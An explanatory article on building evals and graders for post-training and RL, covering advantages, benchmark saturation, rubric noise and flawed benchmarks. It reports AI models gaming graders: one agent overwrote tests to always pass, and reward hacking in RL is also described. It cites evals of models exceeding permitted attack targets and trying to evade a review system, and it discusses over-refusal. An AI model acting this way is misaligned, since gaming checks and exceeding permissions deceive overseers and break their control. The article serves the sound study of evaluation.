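# Evals for post-training and reasoning models: how they are built and how they guide reinforcement learning experiments

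## What an eval is and where it fits in post-training

An eval tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a grading rule to the output. Early evals for language models resembled school exams. Many current ones are more like work tasks, in which the model reads files, runs commands and changes code that a program then checks. A benchmark is an eval published so that others can run it on their own models.

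Post-training is all the training that comes after a model's initial training on text. Developers rely on evals long before they release a model to the public. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for a course on post-training, Lambert says that developers use benchmark scores to settle every training decision the course covers, from the mix of data to which saved copy of the model to release.

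### From base model to reasoning model or agent

The initial training produces a base model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A base model continues whatever it receives, so a bare question may draw more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into a model that answers, and then into one that reasons at length or acts through software. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published an open recipe with three training stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, kept the same order for a family of models whose data and intermediate checkpoints anyone can inspect. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training.)

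Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The model learns to imitate worked examples, about 2.3 million of them for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Many include a long chain of thought, generated by other reasoning models, before the answer. A model that will act as an agent also needs examples of tool calls, which are structured requests that surrounding software carries out, such as a web search. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the team collected about 29,000 examples with real tools and 200,000 with simulated ones.

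Preference tuning trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from a model with 0.6 billion. The contrast between the answers mattered more than the quality of the better ones. Fine-tuning an early 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on only the better answers lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while preference tuning on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

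The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced. The model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The Olmo 3 checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer for maths and runs test cases for code. The Olmo 3 team also included general chat, where no program can tell a good reply from a bad one, so a second language model gives each reply a score between 0 and 1.

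Running evals after each training stage shows how that stage changed the model. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7% after preference tuning and 72.5% after RLVR. Another three weeks of RLVR raised the score to 78.1%. AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, showed a decline that the maths scores didn't. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with preference tuning, then fell to 74.2 and finally to 69.1 as reinforcement learning continued.

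### One step of reinforcement learning

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a small coding task in which the agent has to fix a security hole that lets people log in to a program with an empty password.

Suppose this task is in the training set. The training system has the current model attempt the repair eight times, with some randomness in its choices, so that the attempts differ. It runs tests on each result and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Say two attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, and each attempt then receives an advantage, which in the Olmo 3 version is its own reward minus the group's average:

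A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_8)

The two successful attempts each get an advantage of +0.75, and the six failures each get −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failures, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish the correct line of a repair from the other lines. The grader is the only source of information about what the developers want, so reward hacking, in which an attempt passes the grader without properly solving the task, earns the same reward as a real solution.

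If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task at that step. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and sample other prompts until the batch is full. Some recipes also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. The Olmo 3 team left out this division because it gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. The choice may not matter much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of scaling advantages and found similar performance.

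A real training step covers many prompts at once. The standard batch in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues was 48 prompts with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. The updated model then produces the next batch. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of collecting attempts, computing rewards and updating the model. Outside the loop, developers periodically evaluate checkpoints and use the results to help decide whether to continue, change the setup or accept a version. While the Olmo 3 team was developing its recipe on 7-billion-parameter models, evaluation took between 10 and 20% of the computing budget.

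### The parts of an eval

The login repair can also serve as an eval. The *task* is the program with its security hole, the written request to fix it, and the criteria for success. Each attempt is a *trial*. Teams usually run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run.

A *grader* is the logic that scores some aspect of a trial, and one task can have several. Anthropic's sketch has five:

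- tests that confirm the program now refuses an empty password and a missing one
- a language model that judges the quality of the code against a written rubric
- standard tools that scan the code for style, type and security errors
- a check that the security log recorded a blocked login
- a check that the agent read the relevant files, edited one and ran the tests

Anthropic included the full range for illustration. According to the guide, coding evals in practice mostly use tests for correctness and a rubric for quality. The team also has to decide how to combine the results, either by requiring every grader to pass or by setting a threshold for a weighted total.

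The word "harness" refers to two kinds of software. The *agent harness* gives the model tools, manages its context and runs the cycle of action and response. Without one, a model could describe a repair but not make it. The *evaluation harness* runs the whole test. It hands out tasks, records what happens, applies the graders and adds up the results. An agent's score therefore measures the model and its agent harness together. Lambert gives an extreme example from one environment in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one.

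The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and messages. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the login task, the agent might finish by writing that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. That message is part of the transcript, but the outcome is the code, which may still be wrong. For example, the agent may have blocked empty passwords but forgotten to handle missing ones. A grader that read only the final message would still record a success. Anthropic makes the same point with a flight-booking agent, which can announce a booking when the airline's database contains no reservation.

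Even when an eval checks the outcome, someone has to judge what counts as success. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, the loophole gave the user a better result than the expected solution. Someone would have to read the transcript to tell this failure from an ordinary one.

### Four scores that are easy to confuse

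According to Lambert, training and evaluation increasingly share the same environment code. A team with thousands of repair tasks could use the login task for either purpose, and four different numbers might then be called "the score".

| Score | Where the tasks come from | Who uses it, and when | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The prompts the model trains on | The training algorithm, at every step; the team watches the curve | Whether the model is getting more reward on these prompts |
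| Score on validation prompts | The same source, but never in training | The team, at intervals during a run | Whether learning carries over to new prompts of the same kind |
| Development-suite score | Separate evals of the skills the team wants | The team, whenever it compares data, settings or checkpoints | Which option does better on those evals |
| Held-out score | Other evals that the team has not looked at | The team, once its decisions are final | Whether the gains extend past the evals that guided it |

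The training reward is the most plentiful of the four and the easiest to read too much into. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that can prove a program meets its specification. Training reward was recorded at every step and validation reward at every fifth step. The validation reward was lower on average, which is consistent with overfitting to the training prompts. The reward also gave partial credit to programs that compiled but failed verification, so neither curve measured the share of programs that were correct.

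Khatri and colleagues based their whole study on validation prompts. They set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 maths problems and had the model answer each one 16 times every 100 steps. These problems stay the same throughout training, which gives them an advantage over the training reward. The final recipe stops using a prompt once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, so the training average comes from a changing and increasingly difficult pool.

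New prompts from the same source as the training data are still a narrow test. In small-batch runs, Khatri and colleagues saw the validation score keep rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. They found that the two scores were correlated overall, but left open how well a model generalises beyond the kind of problem it trained on.

The gap between training reward and the development suite can be wider. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on a single domain, such as maths or instruction following, it earned more reward in that domain than it did when trained on a mixture, but its benchmark scores were no better. Training only on prompts in the style of IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", raised the IFEval score but lowered the AlpacaEval score. A year earlier, Lambert and colleagues had also found that reward and the score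 on the matching test could rise without raising the average over all evals.

That is why teams use the development suite to make their choices. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues ran evals every 100 training steps and kept a checkpoint that did best on IFEval and MATH, a set of competition math problems. But when a team picks the best of many checkpoints by a score, the winner's score overstates its ability, because some of its lead will be luck. Months of choosing data and settings this way can also fit a model to the quirks of particular tests.

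Developers can check for this with held-out evals. Lambert and colleagues paired their development evals with unseen ones for every skill except safety, and did not look at the unseen scores while developing the models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) proposes that all developers keep some evals unseen and declare which ones. In that project, the gains on the development evals largely carried over to the unseen ones.

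Olmo 3 is a more mixed example. Its final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 93.8 on IFEval, which the team used in development, and 68.1 on IFBench, an unseen test of the same skill. The gap alone proves little because IFBench is harder for most models. Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size from another developer, scored 86.5 on IFEval and 37.3 on IFBench. But Olmo's IFBench score rose from 37.0 after supervised fine-tuning to 68.1 in the final model, so the improvement clearly extended beyond the development test. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison for commercial models because, as Lambert points out, companies don't disclose which public benchmarks they held out and which they tried to improve their scores on. A held-out test also loses its value if its questions have leaked into the training data (contamination).

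### How tests followed training goals

Lambert explains that popular benchmarks change because they reflect what developers are training for at the time. Base models needed a pattern to continue, so prompts included several solved examples before the real question. The standard tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level word problems. The grader could score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options. Chat models arrived in 2022 and 2023, and open-ended conversation has no answer key, so MT-Bench and AlpacaEval used another language model as the judge, while Chatbot Arena collected preferences from a large community of users. As post-training took on more skills in 2023 and 2024, suites grew to cover maths, code, factual accuracy and safety. The Tülu 3 suite dates from that period.

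Reasoning models soon scored so high on those tests that the results no longer separated one model from another. Developers moved to recent mathematics contests and to questions written by doctoral students and professors, such as those in GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. For code they adopted SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software and is graded by the project's own tests. Anthropic notes that scores on the Verified version of that benchmark rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. In the newest evals, an agent carries out whole pieces of professional work inside a harness. The people who wrote the tasks for one of these evals, GDPval, have an average of 14 years' experience in their industries. Lambert cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern agent suite can cost more than $100,000.

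## What evaluation suites for reasoning models and agents measure

Companies publish scores for their models but seldom the full list of evals behind those scores. Olmo 3 is an exception. Ettinger and colleagues report results for its final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on sixteen tests in six areas. The table describes one test from each area and gives the model's score.

| Area | Tests | Example task | How the grader scores it | Score |
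|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OMEGA | AIME 2025: a competition problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | A program compares the number with the reference answer | 78.1 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, ZebraLogic, AGI Eval English | ZebraLogic: a puzzle with clues about who lives in which house | A program compares the completed grid with the only solution | 80.1 |
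| Code | HumanEvalPlus, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench: a problem from a programming contest | Test cases run on the model's program | 83.3 |
| Instruction following | IFEval, IFBench | IFEval: a request with formal conditions, such as a minimum number of words | A program checks each condition | 93.8 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, GPQA | MMLU: a multiple-choice question, such as how large US GDP per head was in 1850 | A program reads the letter the model chose | 86.4 |
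| Chat | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2: an open request of the kind people send to a chatbot | A language model compares the reply with another model's, with a correction for length | 69.1 |

The MMLU question comes from Lambert, who calls it "Internet trivia more than intelligence" but adds that MMLU was a good measure of what models learned in their initial training.

The table of results has no safety tests. The earlier Tülu 3 suite included tests of whether a model answers harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones that sound dangerous. In XSTest, for example, a model should not refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A second model classifies each reply as a refusal or not.

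Scores in different areas can move in opposite directions. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which didn't reason at length, scored 0.9 on AIME 2025, while its successor scored 78.1. But on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and places, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9. Long reasoning can help a model work out an answer, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Rival models also have different strengths, which an average over all sixteen tests would hide. Qwen 3 32B beat the new Olmo by almost 10 points on GPQA and trailed it by 7 on AIME 2025.

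### What agent evals check

Each of the sixteen tests ends when the model has written its answer. Agent evals give the model tools, and most grade what it does with them.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts from a bug report in a popular Python project. According to Anthropic, a repair passes only if it makes the project's failing tests pass without breaking those that already worked. Some of the tasks are flawed. Terminal-Bench covers command-line tasks, such as building the Linux kernel from source code or training a machine-learning model.

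Customer service evals need a second participant to act as the customer. In τ²-bench, a language model plays a shopper or an airline passenger while the agent being tested tries to help. Anthropic sketches a similar task in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. One check tests whether the database shows the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. Another tests whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit and sent a confirmation. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the decision clearly. Using these checks together matters because an agent could please a customer by granting a refund that the policy forbids.

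Computer-use evals have the agent work through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. WebArena runs in a web browser, where a task might be to place an order. The grader checks the shop's database for the order, because a confirmation page could appear even if no order was placed. OSWorld covers a whole operating system, and its scripts inspect files, application settings and databases after the agent finishes. Recent OSWorld results include partial credit, so a score of 72.6% doesn't mean the agent finished 72.6% of the tasks.

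Research tasks are harder to grade because experts can disagree about whether a report is complete, and the facts on the web keep changing. BrowseComp avoids these problems by asking questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. For open-ended reports, Anthropic suggests using separate graders to check that the sources support each claim, check that the report includes the facts a good answer must have, and assess the quality of the sources.

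Like GDPval, APEX tests professional work. According to Lambert, its task writers average more than seven years' experience at firms such as Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. Some professional tasks have an exact answer. For example, in one test on OpenAI's list of professional evals, a model transcribes printed string quartets into digital notation and is scored on how close its result is to a correct transcription.

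Reports and presentations have no reference answer to check against, and the way they are graded can change which model comes out ahead. AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work eval, gives each model both a percentage score on a rubric and an Elo rating based on comparing outputs in pairs. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) shows Fable 5.2 ahead of the company's cheaper Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 66.1% to 61.2%, but slightly behind it on Elo, 1785 to 1800.

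### What developers reported in autumn 2026

The evals that companies now report with their models are very different from those in the Olmo 3 table. The Fable 5.2 page lists 14 evals, and the release page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model from September, has 40 rows of scores. Of the 16 Olmo 3 tests, only GPQA appears on either page, as a difficult subset called GPQA Diamond. Most of the other evals on the two pages are agent tasks in coding, office work, science and cybersecurity.

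Fable 5.2 scored much higher than Fable 5.1 on some evals. Its score rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, and from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding eval. Anthropic's table also shows that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

Evaluation results now include cost as well as scores. OpenAI announced in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported independent coding-agent tests in which Google's new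 model scored 59 at $6.86 per task, while Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47.

These numbers also depend on how long the developers let a model work. OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort settings, while Anthropic generally reports the score at the highest setting. These can differ because a model sometimes scores lower at a higher effort setting. On GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, Artificial Analysis measured 33.4% for Neon at high effort and 28.0% at the setting above it.

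Companies also describe achievements outside any suite. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. A single success like this shows that the model can do the task, but not how often it would succeed.

Lambert says that laboratories work to improve their scores on about 50 prioritised evals and report only a subset at the end. He gives no source for the figure, and his own work has been on open models such as Olmo. OpenAI's page offers some support for his account, since it includes internal evals of design, data science and database migration. But it doesn't show how many other evals OpenAI ran or how the model scored on them.

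### What a model can do and how it behaves

A model may be able to do a task but behave badly while doing it, for example by exceeding its permissions or inventing a fact instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Developers test for such behaviour with separate evals, which OpenAI puts in their own table.

One of these evals is a trap built into ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model faces a difficult or impossible task, and the eval records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Another eval tests whether an agent tries to get around Auto-Review, a system that can deny it permission to take an action. GPT-6 Astra didn't try, even when OpenAI made the denial easy to evade and the task impossible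 to finish without evading it.

OpenAI designed and ran these two tests, and the table gives no results for other companies' models. A third test, which measures harmful side effects during computer use, includes other companies' models. GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates don't estimate how often the models cause such harm in ordinary use.

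Honesty evals can produce very different numbers depending on what they count as a falsehood. GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, which concerns misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities. AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions on many topics, and its hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though only Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore knows a great deal but still tends to guess when it doesn't know the answer, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

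Instruction-following scores reflect both what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that fails an IFEval task with a word limit gets the same score whether it was unable to count its words or ignored the limit.

Safeguards can also blur the distinction. Fable models pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an independent evaluation, let two older Claude models take over when Fable refused, then recalculated the scores with every such task counted as a failure. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 score fell from 85.0% to 79.0%. On SRE Bench, where the older models had taken over on 195 of 262 tasks, the score fell from 22.9% to 10.7%. Neither score isolates Fable's ability, because the higher one includes other models' work and the lower one counts refusals as inability.

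System cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, also assess behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic reported an automated alignment assessment that looked for deception and for cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. It found low levels of both, similar to those of an older model. In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported its strongest cybersecurity capabilities so far and raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evals, which are tests of capability.

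### Saturation

An eval is saturated when models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. The ceiling is usually below 100% because some answer keys are wrong. Lambert puts it at 90 to 95% for most evals.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now near the maximum. A table compiled by R&D World (2026) from developers' documents lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. Small differences at this level can still mean a large change in the number of failures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, only 6.9 points below Mythos 5, but it failed 11.4% of the tasks, while Mythos 5 failed 4.5%, or about 60% fewer. As scores rise, though, flawed tasks make up a larger share of the remaining failures, which makes further progress harder to see.

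The scores that OpenAI published for its September model and the one before it show how much a compressed range can hide.

| Eval | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 2.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
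| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 |

Judged by GPQA alone, the new model seems barely better. Its 1.4-point lead is about as large as the variation in GPQA results between identical runs in the Olmo 3 project. Both models answered nearly all the questions correctly, so the stronger one had little room to score higher. Terminal-Bench Science, which covers scientific research workflows, had many tasks that only the newer model could do. The ARC-AGI-3 gap calls for some caution because OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in its own harness with two changed settings.

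Scores near zero are just as uninformative. In the Olmo 3 results, OLMo 2 scored 0.9 on AIME 2025 and Apertus, another open model, scored 0.1. On MATH, an easier benchmark, they scored 49.2 and 36.2. A team training a weak model therefore needs easier tests than a team training a strong one.

Benchmark developers respond to saturation by releasing harder versions, on which the same model can score lower. Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Vals AI's tests and 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's table. Models may soon saturate the harder version too. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to saturation with a single new model.

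### Capability evals and regression evals

A saturated eval can still help detect when an agent gets worse. Anthropic distinguishes capability evals, which measure what an agent can do well, from regression evals, which check that it can still do what it did before. A capability eval should start with a low pass rate, so the team has room to improve. A regression eval should have a pass rate of nearly 100%, and any clear decline is a sign that something has broken.

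The same tasks can serve both purposes in turn. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of trials on a set of security repairs like the login task. The team uses this set to compare changes until the agent passes 99% of the time. By then the set can't show which of two good versions is better, so the team moves it to the regression suite and writes harder tasks for the capability suite. If the pass rate later drops to 90%, failures have increased tenfold, and the team knows to look for the cause. Descript, which makes video-editing software, regularly runs separate suites for the two purposes.

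Models also regress on evals that are far from saturated, and an average can hide the regression. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol, the new model scored 2 points higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index but 3 points lower on the firm's index for coding agents. Most of that loss came from a 14-point drop on one eval, SWE-Atlas-QnA, where the new model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

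## Building tasks and graders

A saturated suite needs new tasks, and good ones are hard to write. Faulty tasks and graders have distorted scores on several benchmarks that AI companies cite when they release models.

### Writing the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Early in development, a set this small can detect the effect of a change to an agent, because the effect is often large. Many teams put off building evals because they think they need hundreds of tasks. The tasks can come from the checks that developers run by hand before a release, and from bug reports and support requests once the product has users. If a customer reports getting into an account with an empty password, the team can turn that report into a login repair task.

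The team then writes a specification. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts, working separately, would agree on whether an attempt passes. The description must also cover everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench showed that an agent could write a correct script and still fail if the task didn't say where to save it and the tests looked for it in one particular place. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. This penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions.

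Adding a sentence to the prompt is sometimes enough to keep sound code from failing the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which explains how the group runs the benchmark, says that the prompt includes an instruction not to modify the tests. Epoch grades the repair with the project's original tests, so a model that renamed a method could fail even if its code was sound.

Each task also needs a reference solution, a known answer that passes every grader. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. If a frontier model fails all 100 trials of a task, Anthropic first suspects that the task is broken.

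The set should include cases where a behaviour is wrong as well as cases where it is right. When Anthropic built evals for web search in its chatbot, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, the team might have ended up with a model that searches for almost everything. The login task in Anthropic's sketch has the same weakness, because a program that refused every login would pass both password tests. It needs a third test, in which a user with the right password gets in.

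### Isolating each trial

Every trial should start from a clean copy of the environment. Leftover files or a shortage of memory can make many trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftover files can also give the agent an unfair advantage, as in some of Anthropic's internal evals, where Claude looked at the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier trials.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) describes more serious leaks. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. By replacing each test with one that always passes, the agent could score 100% without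 completing any tasks.

An environment can also change after the benchmark's release. Thirteen of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks broke because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. That lowered one agent's score in the Chrome section by 28 points. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment at release.

### Choosing graders

A grader can accept work that doesn't meet the request (a false pass) or reject work that does (a false failure).

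| Grader | Typical cause of a false pass | Typical cause of a false failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, such as tests or a database check | The tests cover only part of the request | The tests require a detail that the request never mentioned | Anything a program can check, because it is fast, cheap and repeatable |
| Language model | The rubric is vague, or the judge accepts an empty reply | The judge's verdict varies from run to run | Open-ended work, after comparison with human grades |
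| Human expert | A tired reviewer overlooks an error | Experts apply different standards | Checking the other graders, because it is slow and expensive |

Anthropic advises teams to grade with code where possible, use a model where necessary, and use people sparingly to check the results. It also recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches the designers didn't expect. A grader that requires certain tool calls in a certain order would fail those approaches.

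Partial credit makes scores more informative. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. But points for easy parts can outweigh a serious fault. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) addresses this risk in a benchmark of 100 coding tasks written by practising engineers. Each grader awards partial credit on weighted criteria but also sets conditions that the solution must meet, based on what a project's maintainer would refuse to accept.

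Grading errors shift scores and also shrink the differences between models. Suppose a model truly succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and the grader falsely fails a share f of the good attempts and falsely passes a share p of the bad ones. The measured score is then

measured score = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)p

Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark, audited the graders of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and found 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. If this means that the graders accept 8% of incorrect solutions and reject 25% of correct ones, a model that solves 60% of the tasks would score 48.2%, one that solves 80% would score 61.6%, and a perfect model would score 75%. The gap between the first two models would shrink from 20 points to about 13.

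### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into separate criteria, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual way of combining the verdicts, which is to divide the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets by the total of all the positive weights. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights.

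For example, a rubric for the refund conversation might give 5 points for explaining the decision and 3 for saying when the money will arrive, and subtract 4 for promising something the policy forbids. A reply that did all three would score (5 + 3 − 4) / 8, or 0.5.

Before relying on a model judge, a team has to compare its verdicts with those of experts on the same outputs. Counting false passes and false failures separately is safer than relying on a single agreement rate. If 90% of the replies in the sample are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time while missing every bad reply. When the judge and the experts disagree, the cause may be a vague criterion that the team can rewrite.

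Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't have to invent a reason. It recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality, each with its own rubric. Once the judges' verdicts match human grades well, occasional human checks are enough. Descript moved from manual grading to model judges in this way, using criteria from its product team and periodically comparing the judges' grades with human ones.

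### The same grader as a training reward

A grader with a few errors may be good enough for an eval but still be a poor reward. Running an eval doesn't change the model, so a false pass only raises the score a little. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat any attempt that passes, including one that passed by mistake.

Suppose the login task has only its two password tests, and that one of eight attempts is a proper repair, another refuses every login, and the other six fail. The first two both receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.75. Refusing every login is easier than repairing the program, so it may appear more often in the next batch and be reinforced further. It could grow from one attempt in eight to the model's normal behaviour, whether or not the model exploits the grader deliberately. False failures also do damage, because a correct repair that the tests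 reject receives a negative advantage whenever another attempt passes, so training makes it less likely.

Rubrics add noise from the judge. Yin and colleagues studied this noise by having a model judge apply each criterion several times to each of 16 answers to the same prompt. To be useful, a criterion must produce verdicts that differ between answers, or the model being trained has nothing to learn from it. The judge must also reach the same verdict when it sees the same answer again.

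Let v be a single verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and q the probability that the judge passes a given answer on that criterion. The variance of the verdicts has two parts:

Var(v) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first part comes from real differences between the answers, as the judge sees them, and the second from the judge's inconsistency. With one verdict per answer, nobody can tell the two apart. Repeated verdicts make it possible to estimate φ, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences. If the team averages K verdicts per answer, that share rises to

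ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.2, stable differences account for only 20% of the variation in single verdicts, but 56% of the variation in averages of five verdicts. The RAR² method estimates the probability that ρ is at least one half, and removes a criterion from a prompt's reward if that probability is too low. It keeps the criterion if there is too little evidence to decide.

On HealthBench, more than 40% of the signals from the grading criteria were unstable during training. Removing the unreliable criteria raised the average score on five test sets by 3.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.7 points for a 30-billion-parameter model. The comparison models also trained on averages of repeated verdicts, so the gain came from dropping criteria and not just from running the judge more often. Five verdicts per answer were enough, and the method added less than 3% to training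 time because the judge calls ran in parallel.

A stable judge can still be inaccurate. When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than that of a judge that reasoned at high effort. RAR² can't detect a judge that makes the same mistake every time, as long as its verdicts differ between answers. The reported gains also depend partly on model judges, because the test sets use rubrics too. It is somewhat reassuring that, on samples from training, the verdicts RAR² retained agreed with three human experts more than 95% of the time.

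### Testing the graders

A grader needs to be tested on bad solutions as well as a reference solution, which shows only that it accepts one good answer. For each ExpertCrowd-SWE task, Pigott checked that the reference solution scored 1.0 and that both the unchanged code and a change with no effect scored 0. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly classify alternative, lazy and adversarial solutions. For the login task, a lazy solution might block empty passwords but not missing ones, and an adversarial one might tamper with the tests.

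Zhu and colleagues collected checks of this kind in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Two of its three parts cover conditions for a meaningful score. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill in question. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The third part covers what developers should report, such as known flaws, statistical uncertainty and the scores of trivial agents.

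Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. They found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. Their measurements, along with one they cite from earlier work, show how large the resulting errors can be.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
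| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepts empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests miss some errors | Agents pass 5.2% of tasks with incorrect repairs |

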